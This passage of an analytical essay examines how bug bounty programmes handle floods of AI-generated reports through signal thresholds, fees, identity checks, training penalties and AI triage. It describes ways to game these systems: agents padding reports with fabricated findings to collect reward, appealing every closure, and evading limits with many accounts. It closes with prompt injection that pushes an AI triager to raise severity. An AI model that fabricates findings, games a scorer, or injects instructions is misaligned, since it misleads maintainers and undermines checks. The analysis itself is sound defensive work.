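With Φ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, this is 0.4/0.45, or 89%. Suppose the hacker has 100 suspicions and ten are real. To reach 50% accuracy, the hacker can send only ten false ones and must throw away the other 80. Since nine checks in ten expose a false suspicion, finding those 80 takes about 89 checks.

The formula for signal turns HackerOne's settings into accuracy thresholds, again if every counted report is either resolved or "not applicable":

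| Minimum signal | Valid share needed | Share to check if 10% are real | Share to check if 30% are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 33% | 78% | 14% |
| 0.0 | 42% | 84% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 89% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 67% | 94% | 79% |

Even the most lenient setting makes a reporter with weak leads check most of them. The person in the earlier example, whose time was worth $50 an hour, found 74 suspected flaws and checked none. With a 50% threshold and 15 minutes per check, that person would stop searching after finding about 71. The programme would receive about seven invalid reports instead of 66 and lose less than half a valid report.

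### Limits on volume and deductions for errors

The second policy that Laszka and colleagues examine is a rate threshold, which caps the number of reports a hacker can send. Each false report takes a place that a real one could have used, so the hacker has a reason to check suspicions before reporting them. Suppose the cap is 20 and one suspicion in ten is a real flaw. A hacker with 100 suspicions could check 89 of them and send ten real reports and ten false ones. But the hacker could also stop searching after 20 suspicions and send them all unchecked, with only two real flaws among them.

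Laszka and colleagues themselves propose a validation reward. Despite the name, the version they analyse raises the bounty for valid reports and deducts an amount δ for each invalid one. Checking a report is then worthwhile if it costs less than (1 − Φ)·δ. For someone with Φ = 0.1 whose checks cost $12.50 each, δ would have to exceed $13.89.

They compared the three policies in a simulation in which 20% of suspicions were real and a valid report was worth ten times the cost of processing one. They then added a second type of hacker who was much slower at checking. The table gives the improvement in the programme's net benefit over having no policy:

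| Policy | One type of hacker | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Rate threshold | 55% | 13% |
| Validation reward | 69% | 52% |

The validation reward did best with a mix of hackers because each could stop when further checks took more effort than they saved, whereas a threshold holds everyone to the same standard. The rate threshold was also risky, since a badly chosen cap could leave the programme worse off than no cap. These percentages depend on the chosen parameters, so they are more useful for comparing the policies than for predicting what a real programme would gain.

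Solving the model's equations for the 70% result shows that invalid reports fall by 93%, but valid reports also fall by 24% because the extra checking makes searching less profitable. The threshold in that case was 74% accuracy, or a signal of about 3.9, which HackerOne describes as very restrictive. When the bounty was too low, none of the policies helped, and strict ones could drive hackers away.

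Scores can also discourage people from reporting flaws they have already found. The security researcher Wladimir Palant normally reported every issue, however minor, but found that too many minor reports on Bugcrowd would lower Palant's rating and put invitations to private programmes at risk.

### How people get around the rules

In May 2025, curl began asking every reporter whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the report. Willison (2025) quotes the announcement, in which Stenberg warned that anyone who said yes would face a stream of follow-up questions. Reporters who had used AI could therefore avoid extra work by lying. According to Brockmeier, the declaration worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting to AI use.

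Stenberg also announced an instant ban for anyone who sent AI slop, but a banned user could open a new account the next day. Curl tried public shaming too. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026), its security page warned that the project would ridicule people who wasted its time. Stenberg said this worked to some degree but didn't end the bad reports. Shaming probably works best on people who report under their own name or want to work in security. It has less effect on someone with a disposable account, and many of curl's reporters didn't realise their reports were bad.

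Other reporters kept their accounts and avoided the penalty by closing their own bad reports, as evilginx did, according to CyberInsider. This still works, and a self-closed report doesn't affect signal either. But HackerOne no longer gives back the trial report, so a low-signal reporter who does this now uses up one of three chances. Someone who already meets a programme's requirement could still send guesses and withdraw each one when a triager starts asking questions.

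HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* lists more elaborate schemes under "reputation farming". Reporters may not submit other people's work, press for a more favourable verdict to protect their score, or trick staff into helping launch a fake programme. The owner of a fake programme could approve their own reports.

An operator could also exploit the refill rule if its agent can reliably find small, genuine flaws in unpaid programmes. Submitting one of these after every three guesses would prevent a long pause, so only a quarter of the operator's reports would need to be valid. The *Code of Conduct* provides some protection against this on a large scale, since mass submission of unverified reports brings a final warning at the first offence and a 12-month ban at the second. It also treats a repeated pattern of inflated severity as a violation, even though a reporter loses no points for a single overrated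 flaw.

### Restricted programmes in 2026

Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript outside a browser, received over 30 reports between December 15 and January 15, more than its volunteers could handle. The project's *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) set a minimum signal of 1.0 but let new researchers continue as usual. In February the project closed its HackerOne programme to newcomers with no signal and asked them to contact the security team through a chat service instead.

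In March, Bugcrowd announced that it would review any account with ten or more consecutive invalid reports, and that it could suspend the account for 30 days if the reports came from unchecked automation. A reporter who is right one time in ten will reach ten failures in a row after about 19 reports on average, while one who is right half the time would take more than 2,000. The rule separates good reporters from bad ones quite well, but someone with several accounts can send nine invalid reports in a row from each without triggering a review.

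GitHub split its programme in July. GitHub (2026) gives these payments for reports from July 27 onwards:

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's new public bounty rates are at most half the old ones at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). The public programme also has a signal requirement, and people who don't meet it get a few trial submissions.

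This gives a public reporter much more to lose from a bad record, since the same high-severity flaw earns $15,000 more inside the private programme. But one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones will qualify a researcher for that programme, with no stated limit on failures. An agent that sent enough reports could collect seven low-severity findings, so keeping careless operators out depends mostly on the signal requirement.

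Ellis accepts such restrictions as a way to gain time but calls them "a bandaid at best" in the long run. A vulnerability is a risk to the company whoever finds it, and turning the finder away doesn't remove the risk. Ellis thinks the real problem is that triage can't process the reports that arrive, and would rather improve reports through education and better tools. A company that misses a reported flaw can also lose the researcher's goodwill, and the next person to find the flaw may not report it.

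The strength of that objection depends on the cost of reading the excluded reports. Suppose newcomers are right one time in 50. At 30 to 60 minutes per report and $150 an hour, a programme would spend $3,750 to $7,500 on triage for each real flaw they found. Shutting newcomers out might be reasonable if most of those flaws were minor, but not if some were critical. Cheaper triage strengthens Ellis's case. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes an AI system that assesses a report for about $2, so a first look at those 50 reports would cost about $100, though the system agrees with human decisions only 85% of the time.

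### Account, operator or model version

When a human researcher has one account, the score and the skill belong to the same person, but an AI agent's account, operator and model can each change separately. HackerOne attaches reputation to the account. Its *Researcher Business Accounts* says that a company has one account and one reputation, which doesn't transfer to individual accounts, and that there is no separate way to register an AI agent.

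A score can therefore outlast the model that produced it. Suppose an operator's account has 60 counted reports from the past year, 80% of them valid, for a signal of 4.6. The operator then switches to a cheaper model that is right one time in ten. The account can send another 45 reports, about 40 of them invalid, before its signal falls to 1.0. A person would take weeks to write that many, and the score would drop along the way, but an agent could send them all before the first verdict arrived. Conversely, an operator who installs a much better model has to wait for the old failures to be outweighed or to pass out of the 365-day window. HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation* noted that past performance is a poor guide to future results, though it was describing people who learn from their mistakes.

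Attaching the score to the model version wouldn't solve this, because careful and careless operators use the same public models, and an agent's accuracy also depends on its instructions, tools and the checks it runs. The operator controls all of these and decides what to submit, so the score is best attached to the operator. An operator could also declare major changes to its system, and the programme could cap the account's submissions until the first verdicts on the changed system's reports came in.

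An accuracy threshold may work better when it applies to an agent's operator than when it applies to a person hunting for bugs. In the earlier example, an agent that cost $1 an hour sent 152 reports, 137 of them invalid. Even if each check cost $2, which is what Elastic pays to assess a report, the operator could meet a 50% threshold for about $270, out of around $15,000 in bounties. The programme would receive about 15 invalid reports and lose almost none of the valid ones, because such a small cost hardly affects how long the agent searches. Operators can also check every report, whereas a person may tire of it.

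The check must reject enough false suspicions, though. If 10% of an agent's suspicions are real, a check that keeps all the real ones must reject 89% of the false ones for half the submitted reports to be valid. If only one suspicion in 500 is real, it must reject 99.8%. The sceptical bot that Thacker and a colleague added to their automated bounty hunter raised the valid share from 20% to 40%. That improvement would raise an account's signal from −2.6 to −0.2, just short of HackerOne's default.

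The threshold doesn't deter an agent that has no stake in later reports, and an agent's run may end before a triager reads its first one. The rule then works only if the operator cares about losing the right to submit, and an operator with many spare accounts may not. A hundred accounts with three trial reports each could send 300 unchecked reports before all of them had to pause.

### The same rule in a training reward

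Training could give the model itself a reason to be accurate. The simplest way is to copy the validation reward, so that the scorer gives b points for a valid report, deducts δ for an invalid one and gives zero for no report. If the chance that a finding is real is p, reporting it raises the expected reward when

p·b > (1 − p)·δ, or p > δ / (b + δ).

When δ equals b, training favours reporting a finding only if it is more likely real than not. When δ is nine times b, the finding must be more than 90% likely to be real. Each report carries its own penalty, so several certain findings don't make room for a few guesses, as they can for a reporter with a good signal.

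The trainer could also apply the accuracy threshold directly by giving the whole attempt zero reward if fewer than half of its reports are valid. That would be easier to game, because an agent with three valid findings could add three fabricated ones without losing anything. If the scorer accepted one of the fabricated findings, the agent would earn more reward.

Both versions depend on the scorer recognising false reports. If it catches a fraction d of them, an invented report earns (1 − d)·b − d·δ on average. When δ equals b, inventing reports loses points only if the scorer catches more than half of them. A larger penalty can compensate for a weaker scorer, but it may also teach the model to report nothing. With δ equal to b, a model that is right one time in ten would lose 0.8b per report on average, so it would score better by reporting nothing. A strict threshold can similarly drive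 away hackers who could have contributed valid reports. A trainer could start with a small penalty and raise it as the model became more accurate.

HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) forbids companies from training models on data or reports obtained through the platform without permission, so operators can't simply use HackerOne's verdicts to train for accuracy. They would need their own scorer, with test applications where they already knew which flaws were real.

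## Fees, identity checks and changes to what is paid for

A bad reputation affects only a reporter's later submissions, so it doesn't deter someone with spare accounts. A fee has to be paid before anyone reads the report. In the early 2000s the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed a market in which testers would compete to report defects and pay the cost of processing their own reports. In the model of Laszka and colleagues, that would shift the processing cost C from the programme to the hacker, who would then have a reason to discard false suspicions instead of reporting them.

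HackerOne and Bugcrowd built their platforms without charging reporters a fee. When curl ended its bounty, Stenberg explained why the project wouldn't charge one either. Collecting small payments from many countries is complicated, disputes and reversed charges create more work, and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. He thought dropping the bounty was the better solution, but didn't rule out a fee later.

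### One SOL per report

In October 2026, Jump Crypto introduced a fee for vulnerability reports about Firedancer, its software for processing transactions on the Solana blockchain. Each report costs 1 SOL, a unit of Solana's currency worth about $100 (吳, 2026, *AI垃圾訊息攪局 Jump Crypto對Firedancer漏洞報告開徵1 SOL提報費*). The payment permanently removes the coin from circulation, so nobody receives it. Jump doesn't refund the fee if the report is invalid, out of scope or a duplicate. It also limits reports to 3,000 characters to stop people from sending long AI-written texts.

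The Ethereum Foundation, which runs a bounty programme for another blockchain, also makes reporters destroy a small amount of that blockchain's currency. Stenberg's practical objections matter less for these programmes because people who test blockchain software usually have the currency already, and nobody can reverse the payment.

Without a fee, an invented report is worth sending if p·b > s, where p is its chance of success, b the bounty and s the cost of writing it. A fee F changes the condition to

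p·b > s + F.

For a $1,000 bounty and a report that costs ten cents to write, the fee raises the break-even chance from one in 10,000 to just over 10%. This threshold depends on the price of SOL, and at $73 it would be 7.3%. It also falls as bounties rise. Jump doubled its standard rewards until November 20, and an invented report that could earn $2,000 needs only a 5% chance. For a $10,000 bounty, 1% is enough, so a flat fee gives the least protection against false reports on the largest bounties.

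A programme could instead charge a tenth of the award that the reporter claims. An invented report would then need a 10% chance of being paid to break even, whatever severity it claimed, and overstating severity would raise the fee. But someone who found a critical flaw worth $30,000 would have to risk $3,000 to report it.

The fee also makes checking worthwhile. In the earlier example, a person who was right one time in ten and had a language model write the reports could save only nine cents per finding by checking first. With a $100 fee, checking saves

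(1 − 0.1) × ($0.10 + $100) ≈ $90

per finding, far more than the $12.50 that a 15-minute check costs. The fee also puts a price on triage verdicts. A firm that wanted 1,000 of them as training signals would have to pay $100,000.

### What the fee costs an honest reporter

The main risk for an honest reporter is that someone else has already reported the flaw. From April 9 to May 9, 2026, Jump held a competition with a prize pool of up to $1 million, and 162 researchers sent 809 reports. These described 127 distinct security problems, and nearly half of the valid reports were duplicates. Immunefi's *Audit Comp* shows that the competition rewarded duplicates as long as nobody had publicly disclosed a fix, so participants had little reason to avoid them.

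Suppose that half of all valid reports are still duplicates, and that only the first report of a flaw earns the bounty. A valid report of a flaw with a $1,000 bounty then earns $500 on average, or $400 after the $100 fee. At Walshe and Simpson's average low-severity award of $225, the expected payment falls from $112.50 to $12.50. Many people would stop reporting minor flaws, which may suit an overworked team but would leave those flaws in the software.

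A fee has a much stronger effect on copies of the same agent. In the earlier example, 20 copies each sent ten reports and earned an average of 1.4 bounties, worth $315 at the low-severity rate. Each copy's fees would come to $1,000, so the operators would have to stop or submit only findings that other copies were likely to miss. Unlike checks that run the exploit, a fee therefore discourages duplicates.

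Jump could protect honest reporters by taking a deposit and returning it for every valid report. Reporters would still have a reason to check their findings, because a false report would cost them $100. But if Jump also returned the deposit for duplicates, copies of an agent could submit the same flaw without losing anything.

Destroying the money has one advantage over either arrangement, because the company doesn't profit from the fee when it rejects a report. The company can still avoid paying a bounty by calling a new flaw a duplicate, and the reporter then loses $100 as well. Immunefi requires Firedancer to prove that an issue is already known before rejecting a report for that reason, and a fee makes such a rule more important.

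The amount is reasonable by Schechter's standard. Elastic estimates that triage takes 30 to 60 minutes, which would cost $75 to $150 if a senior engineer's time costs $150 an hour. There is no good evidence yet on how well the fee works, and the temporary increase in rewards will make its early effects hard to measure.

### Who is behind the account

HackerOne has tried to make accounts harder to replace. Lee reports that in the third quarter of 2026 it began requiring identity verification from anyone submitting to a bug bounty programme. Programmes that accept reports without offering bounties stayed open to everyone.

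The identity check makes bans and submission limits harder to evade, because an operator who wanted 100 accounts would now need 100 people willing to lend their identities, not just 100 email addresses. But it doesn't reveal which model wrote a report or how many agents are behind an account. It also doesn't prove that a human expert confirmed an agent's findings, as HackerOne requires.

A case in Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* shows another limit. In 2022 Sophos paid a pseudonymous researcher $20,000 for reporting a previously unknown flaw in one of its products. The researcher claimed to be in Japan, but their device's internet address was in China. Sophos later found that attackers had exploited the flaw before the report arrived. It doesn't have enough evidence to link the researcher to those attacks, but suspects someone may have used the flaw and then sold it to the company.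 An identity check might have exposed the false location, but it couldn't have shown what the person had done with the flaw.

Sophos also mentions that a programme could test reporters' conduct by planting decoys that look like vulnerabilities but aren't, and seeing who reports them. This would catch pipelines that submit suspicious code without testing it, whoever owns the account. The idea began half as a joke, and Sophos doesn't say it has tried it.

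Reports to HackerOne kept growing despite identity checks. Submissions were 22% higher in the third quarter than in the second, although the share of useful reports was improving. HackerOne also introduced automatic closures and hired more triagers in the same period, so Lee's figures don't show how much of the improvement came from identity checks.

### What happened after curl stopped paying

A programme can remove the financial motive for fraud by ending its bounty. Curl's bounty ran from April 2019 to the end of January 2026 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. The share of submissions that were real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Stenberg hoped that ending the payments would discourage "made up lies".

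Stenberg described the normal flow of reports in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). The latest figures in the table come from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

| Date | Bounty | Main channel | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | 3–4 a week |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Far fewer |
| Around May 2026 | No | HackerOne | More than one a day |
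| Late October 2026 | No | HackerOne | About 10 a day for several days |

When curl ended its bounty, it also moved its reporting to GitHub, so either change could have caused the fall in reports in February. Stenberg suspected that some senders hadn't found the new address yet. The reports came back when the project returned to HackerOne for its better reporting tools, still without a bounty.

Curl also learned of more real vulnerabilities. The project would have learned of about one every six weeks at 3.5 reports a week and a 5% confirmation rate, and would learn of about one a week at seven reports a week and a 15% rate. Better AI tools arrived in the same months, so this comparison doesn't show what a bounty would have added.

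HackerOne's data from before the change also suggest that money wasn't the whole explanation. Over four quarters, curl's volume rose sharply, while volume stayed flat or fell slightly in comparable open-source programmes that also paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node.js and Rails. Stenberg still thought money was a large part of the problem, but couldn't say why curl had suffered more than the others.

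The new reports still take a lot of time. Earlier in 2026, about 43% described ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg. Some came from AI models that had tried combinations of options no real application was likely to use. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), the project announced that from October 26 it would handle low- and medium-severity reports in public, where more people could help. More than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity.

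### Other programmes that stopped paying

Google first tried narrower restrictions on its open-source bounty programme. According to HWSW's *Az AI slop teljesen felborítja a bug bounty gazdaságtanát* (2026), reports of impossible attacks and of real bugs that didn't matter for security were causing trouble by March. Google then demanded more extensive proof for flaws in projects it classed as OT0 or OT1, and stopped paying for product vulnerabilities in those classed as OT2 or OT3.

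This wasn't enough, and on October 1 Google stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities in the programme until early 2027, because automated submissions had risen sharply and the great majority were invalid.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that curl, which paid nothing, was still receiving little slop that month. Like the earlier contrast with Nextcloud, this fits the idea that bounties attract careless reporters, but the programmes differ too much for it to be strong evidence. Splunk, a software company, reports that Superthread closed its programme and Winston AI temporarily closed its public bounty, but doesn't say what happened to their reports afterwards.

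### Paying more for serious flaws

In July 2024, Google had also raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010 for Tier 0, the systems where a flaw could have global impact. Rewards for the lowest tier didn't change. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it, using data on 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 researchers. It also looked at two Google programmes whose rewards had stayed the same, including the open-source programme that Google later froze.

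The total number of vulnerabilities rose by about 13 a month, or 37%. But the researchers' test for a sudden jump in July 2024 gave an estimate of 10 a month (95% confidence interval −8 to 28), so the increase may not have been due to the rewards. The evidence was stronger for Tier 0, where the same test showed a statistically significant jump of 2.3 a month. The two comparison programmes showed no significant changes.

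The researchers also calculated elasticities, which are the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward. "High merit" means Google's reviewers considered the report exceptionally good.

| Type of report | Monthly number, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.88 → 15.33 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 55% / 230% = 0.24 |
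| High merit | 1.50 → 4.67 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 211% / 157% = 1.34 |

The figure for high merit is quite uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 5.39. Tier 0 had an elasticity of 7.24, but its interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4.

Extra findings were expensive, because Google also paid the new rates for flaws that people would have reported anyway. Its monthly spending on high and critical flaws rose from about $22,600 to $115,900. The increase works out to about $17,000 for each of the 5.45 extra flaws. That may still be cheap for a flaw that could affect millions of people.

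After rewards rose, the number of new researchers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of newcomers was unusually productive, and experienced researchers found more of the valuable flaws. This is encouraging for programmes that want better reports from a similar number of researchers.

However, Wang and colleagues counted only flaws that Google had accepted as vulnerabilities, so their results don't show how many invalid reports the higher rewards attracted. When a bounty triples, an invented report also needs only a third of the chance of being accepted to break even. They ended the study in 2024 to avoid the later spread of AI tools, and an agent's operator can make many more bad guesses than the people they studied.

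Sophos likewise wants to reward depth, such as several flaws combined into a realistic attack, because AI can't yet produce such work easily. It also wants stronger proof. Its engineers once spent part of a weekend on a call trying to reproduce a vivid report that turned out to be entirely fabricated. But proving serious harm can mean going further into a live system. Programmes have usually told researchers to stop early to protect customers' data, so Sophos suggests giving trusted researchers a controlled way to continue.

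### Paying for an accepted fix

A programme could also pay only when it accepts a fix from the reporter. Many programmes already require a report to lead to a code change, but the company can write that change. A patch is harder to fake than a description because it has to stop the attack without breaking the project's tests.

Requiring a fix with each report would still leave maintainers with the slower task of deciding whether the report describes a vulnerability. According to Stenberg's slides, that takes hours or days, while the fix is usually quick, and AI-era reports rarely include one. The rule would also exclude people who test a company's website from outside, because they can't see the code that needs changing.

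Patches can overwhelm maintainers too. In October 2026, Stenberg noticed a steep rise in AI-assisted patches sent to curl, some apparently from people who didn't understand what their agent had written. The project responded by limiting each contributor to two open patches at a time, whether or not they use AI.

### Penalties that reach the agent

An agent's operator pays the submission fee. On a page written for AI systems, the Ethereum Foundation warns that the fee is not refundable and that it will discard any report without a reproducible proof. For most targets, the agent must show the attack on a small test network or in a reproducible test of the blockchain's state, because a test of one isolated piece of code isn't enough. An agent may well follow these instructions, but it loses nothing itself if it ignores them.

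An operator could tell the agent to submit only when the expected bounty exceeds the fee. The agent would then need to estimate accurately how likely it is to be right. If it estimates a 30% chance when the true chance is 5%, each report with a $1,000 bounty and a $100 fee loses the operator $50 on average.

In a contest, the penalty can apply to the system's own score. DARPA, a US defense research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which autonomous systems had to find and repair flaws in software. In the final, the organisers multiplied the points a system earned on a task by

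1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. As a simplified example, suppose that each accurate submission is worth one point:

| Accurate | Wrong | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.94 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.68 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.34 | 3.4 |

This is a mild penalty. A system with ten accurate and ten wrong submissions would raise its expected score by adding any guess with more than about an 11% chance of being right. If the organisers instead deducted a point for each wrong submission, the guess would need more than a 50% chance of being right. The multiplier can't push a score below zero, so a system that has found nothing can guess without losing points.

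A deduction for each wrong report closes that gap, but a model that learns to stay silent in training may then have little chance to learn anything else. Suppose a model is right one time in ten and attempts each task 16 times, as in Xiaomi's training. If it reports something on every attempt, the chance that at least one of the 16 reports is correct is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%.

Now suppose the deductions have taught it to report on only one attempt in 100. The chance of a correct report among the 16 attempts falls to

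1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

In about 85% of the groups, the model would report nothing at all, which leaves no contrast to learn from. In most of the others, its only reports would be wrong, so training would make it even less likely to report anything. The model would end up making very few false reports without getting any better at finding flaws.

A trainer could avoid this by using both the vulnerable and the patched version of each program. The model would earn a point for identifying the flaw in the vulnerable version and a point for reporting nothing in the patched one. A model that never reported a flaw would get half the points, and so would one that reported the flaw in both versions. To score higher, a model would have to tell the two versions apart. The operator of a bounty programme can't award points for reporting nothing because they don't know which parts of the software are free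 of flaws.

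## Human and AI triagers as judges

Bounties, reputation points and training penalties all depend on a triager's verdict, and a working exploit doesn't always settle it. The triager also has to decide whether the software is behaving as intended, who could realistically carry out the attack, and whether the result matters.

Elastic's products show why a validator can't settle these questions. One feature, Watcher, sends web requests to addresses that an administrator chooses. An agent with administrator access could use it to fetch a canary string from an internal server, and a validator would accept it as proof of SSRF. Elastic counts such requests as a flaw only if they bypass a security control or if someone without administrator rights can trigger them. It also counts a single request that exhausts a server's memory as a bug, but treats flooding the server with thousands of requests as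 out of scope. Roughly 40% of the denial-of-service reports it receives describe such floods. A test that only checks whether the server is down would accept both attacks.

Apple faced a similar question about a proof of concept that replaced a macOS application with a malicious one. The attack worked, but Apple decided it wasn't a security issue, partly because the attacker must already be able to run code as the user and can replace only that user's own applications. The forum thread *macOS Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Replace Any App With Malicious Code* (2026) quotes Apple's reply.

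### What 9,942 past decisions show

In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied how companies make these decisions. They collected 9,942 publicly disclosed HackerOne reports from 316 programmes, of which 8,542 were valid and 1,400 invalid. They asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek to judge reports from the text alone, and trained a much smaller model, RoBERTa, on four-fifths of the past verdicts. The table gives the results on the remaining fifth, except for the last row, which is calculated from the full set.

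| Judge | Correct overall | Valid reports recognised | Invalid reports recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.2% | 91.2% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek | 78.9% | 84.6% | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa | 88.1% | 95.6% | 42.5% |
| Accepting every report | 85.9% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5 was right less often than a rule that accepts every report. It would probably be even less useful on a real queue, where far fewer reports are valid. If 25 of every 100 reports were valid, as at HackerOne in March 2026, a judge with GPT-5's error rates would accept about 23 valid reports and 54 invalid ones, so only 30% of the reports it accepted would be valid. This estimate is rough because disclosed reports aren't a random sample.

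Zheng and colleagues categorised the reasons for rejection only for information disclosure, the most common type of flaw in their data, and don't say how often each reason occurred. Some rejected reports described information that was public, harmless or revealed by design. Others concerned another company's software or a system outside the programme's scope, or described a real problem that carried too little risk to act on. In most of these cases the information had actually been disclosed, so a validator would have confirmed the report.

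GPT-5 judged reports much better when the researchers showed it how companies had judged the three most similar past reports, with the reason for any rejection. On information disclosure, it then recognised 86% of invalid reports, up from 29%, and recognised valid ones about as often as before. Giving it a list of the systems in scope lowered its overall accuracy from 78% to 70%. The researchers think such lists are too general to help.

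### Similar reports with different verdicts

The study also found 259 pairs of reports about the same type of weakness that had very similar text but different verdicts. In 155 pairs (60%), the reporter with the higher reputation got the better verdict, and in 66 (25%) the reporter with the lower reputation did. In the other 38 pairs, the reporters had equal reputations. If reputation were unrelated to the outcome, the 221 pairs with unequal reputations should have split about evenly.

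Zheng and colleagues suggest that reputation may sway reviewers in borderline cases. That is plausible, but their main example has another explanation. Two people reported clickjacking, in which an attacker hides a real page inside a fake one and tricks visitors into clicking on it. The first, with a reputation of 8,342, found the flaw in an application from Palo Alto Software, a maker of business-planning tools, which fixed it. The second, with a reputation of 44, sent a nearly identical report about the public website of Kubernetes, an open-source project. Kubernetes marked that report as informative because a click there couldn't change anything sensitive. Both verdicts may well have been correct. Experienced reporters probably also choose targets where a flaw matters.

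A second test has the same problem. Among the reports that RoBERTa rejected, companies had accepted 59% of those from high-reputation reporters and 31% of those from low-reputation ones. But the published error rates imply that companies had accepted about 93% of all reports from high-reputation reporters and 79% from low-reputation ones. That difference alone is enough to produce the gap, since the 59% would have been about 60% if RoBERTa had made errors at the same rates for both groups. The test therefore can't show whether high-reputation reporters received easier treatment or sent better reports.

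An agent trained on such verdicts would learn to find real flaws where those get accepted, but it would also learn whatever else predicts a good verdict. It might send every clickjacking report to the programmes that tend to accept them. If reputation sways reviewers, an agent submitting through a respected account would be rewarded for reports that would have been rejected from a new one. Training would then reinforce whatever those reports had in common, including their style, because the reward doesn't show which part of a report earned it.

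### How Elastic's AI triager works

Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. Its AI system handles only those that HackerOne's own AI has marked for validation. A language model, Claude, first takes each report through eight stages:

1. It summarises what the reporter claims.
2. It decides whether the claim describes a security problem or intended behaviour.
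3. It identifies the realistic attacker, and asks whether the attack would give that person anything they don't already have.
4. It checks that Elastic still supports the product and version.
5. It scores the severity independently of the reporter.
6. It works out whether an automatic test is possible and what environment the test would need.
7. It recommends testing the claim, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting it or asking for more information.
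8. It looks for signs that it has merely adopted the reporter's view.

Elastic considers the third stage the most important. A flaw that only a cluster administrator can exploit may give that person no new powers. The system also uses Elastic's past acceptance rate for each type of report, and requires stronger evidence for types Elastic rarely accepts.

The eighth stage exists because early versions repeated the report's language without checking it in more than 30% of analyses. When a report calls a flaw critical, both people and models tend to start from that rating and look for reasons to agree. Elastic describes this anchoring as the biggest source of wrong verdicts for both.

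A separate reviewer, also Claude, then challenges the analysis. It reads the original report and forms its own view before seeing the first analysis. If the two fundamentally disagree, a person takes over. In Elastic's validation tests, the reviewer caught problems in about 15% of cases, including severity scores that followed the reporter's claim and intended features that the first analysis had treated as flaws. This design prevents the reviewer from copying the first analysis, but both read the same report, so a persuasive one could still mislead both. Cloudflare, which runs its own AI search for flaws, recommends using a different model for validation than for discovery, which should help when the models make different mistakes.

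In the last stage, the system tries the attack in a temporary copy of the product, on a machine that shuts down within 30 minutes. The attack works about half the time. When it fails, the reporter has often tested an old version, or the supposed flaw is expected behaviour in the reporter's configuration. These reports had already passed the earlier stages, so many false claims get through even a careful reading of the text.

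The analysis costs $0.50 to $1.15 per report, and a test adds $0.80 to $4.90. A person still makes the final decision on every report.

### Why agreement with people is not accuracy

Elastic's system agreed with people on 85% of 764 past reports and disagreed on about 115. Whether that is good depends on how many of the reports people rejected. If they had rejected 70%, a program that rejected everything would agree with them 70% of the time and miss every vulnerability.

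The people could also have been wrong. Suppose each verdict was either accept or reject, and the people were right on 90% of reports. A system that agreed with them 85% of the time could be anywhere from 75% to 95% accurate. In the best case, it corrects every human error and makes new errors on 5% of reports. In the worst case, it repeats every human error and makes new ones on another 15%. When a report's framing misleads both people and models, they agree more often even though both are wrong.

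Elastic's other results need similar care. Over five rounds of changes, Elastic raised the system's accuracy on a sample of 300 reports from 75% to 84%, and its precision from 52% to 68%. Precision here means the share of the reports favoured by the system that people had also accepted. After each round, the team studied the errors, added rules to prevent them and retested the system on the same 300 reports, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. When Elastic ran the system on all 3,317 of its past reports, it found problems that had not shown up in the sample: the system accepted too many false injection reports and was too strict with real cross-site scripting reports. As of August 2026, Elastic had not published the system's accuracy on new reports.

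Splunk built a similar system but declined to give an overall accuracy figure for it, because people rarely say what such a figure measures. Splunk instead tracks reopened cases, changed verdicts and reports wrongly matched as duplicates. These measures can reveal errors that the human triagers and the system both made, but only if someone later reopens the case.

### How much the AI decides alone

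Platforms differ in how much they trust AI to triage reports. Bugcrowd says a member of its triage team reviews every submission its AI handles. According to Lee, HackerOne's agents now process close to half of all reports and close clear-cut ones by themselves. HackenProof reportedly triages 70% of submissions without a human.

A high share of automatic decisions isn't evidence that the decisions are right. Lee says that HackerOne's agents match or beat human accuracy, but only on less complex verdicts, while people handle the harder cases. If the agents reach that accuracy by handling the easiest half, it may not hold when the company extends them to the rest.

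HackerOne also lets reporters challenge an automatic closure by commenting on the report, which a person then reviews. This protects honest reporters with little extra work for reviewers, provided that most people comment only when they have a reason. An agent can write a plausible objection to every closure for a fraction of a cent, which would send all its rejected reports back to the human queue. HackerOne may eventually have to limit appeals by account, much as it limits trial reports.

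### Reports written for an AI judge

A report can also contain instructions to the AI that reads it (prompt injection), such as to raise the severity, skip a check or reveal internal information. Elastic considers this the most likely attack on its system because anyone who can file a report can attempt it.

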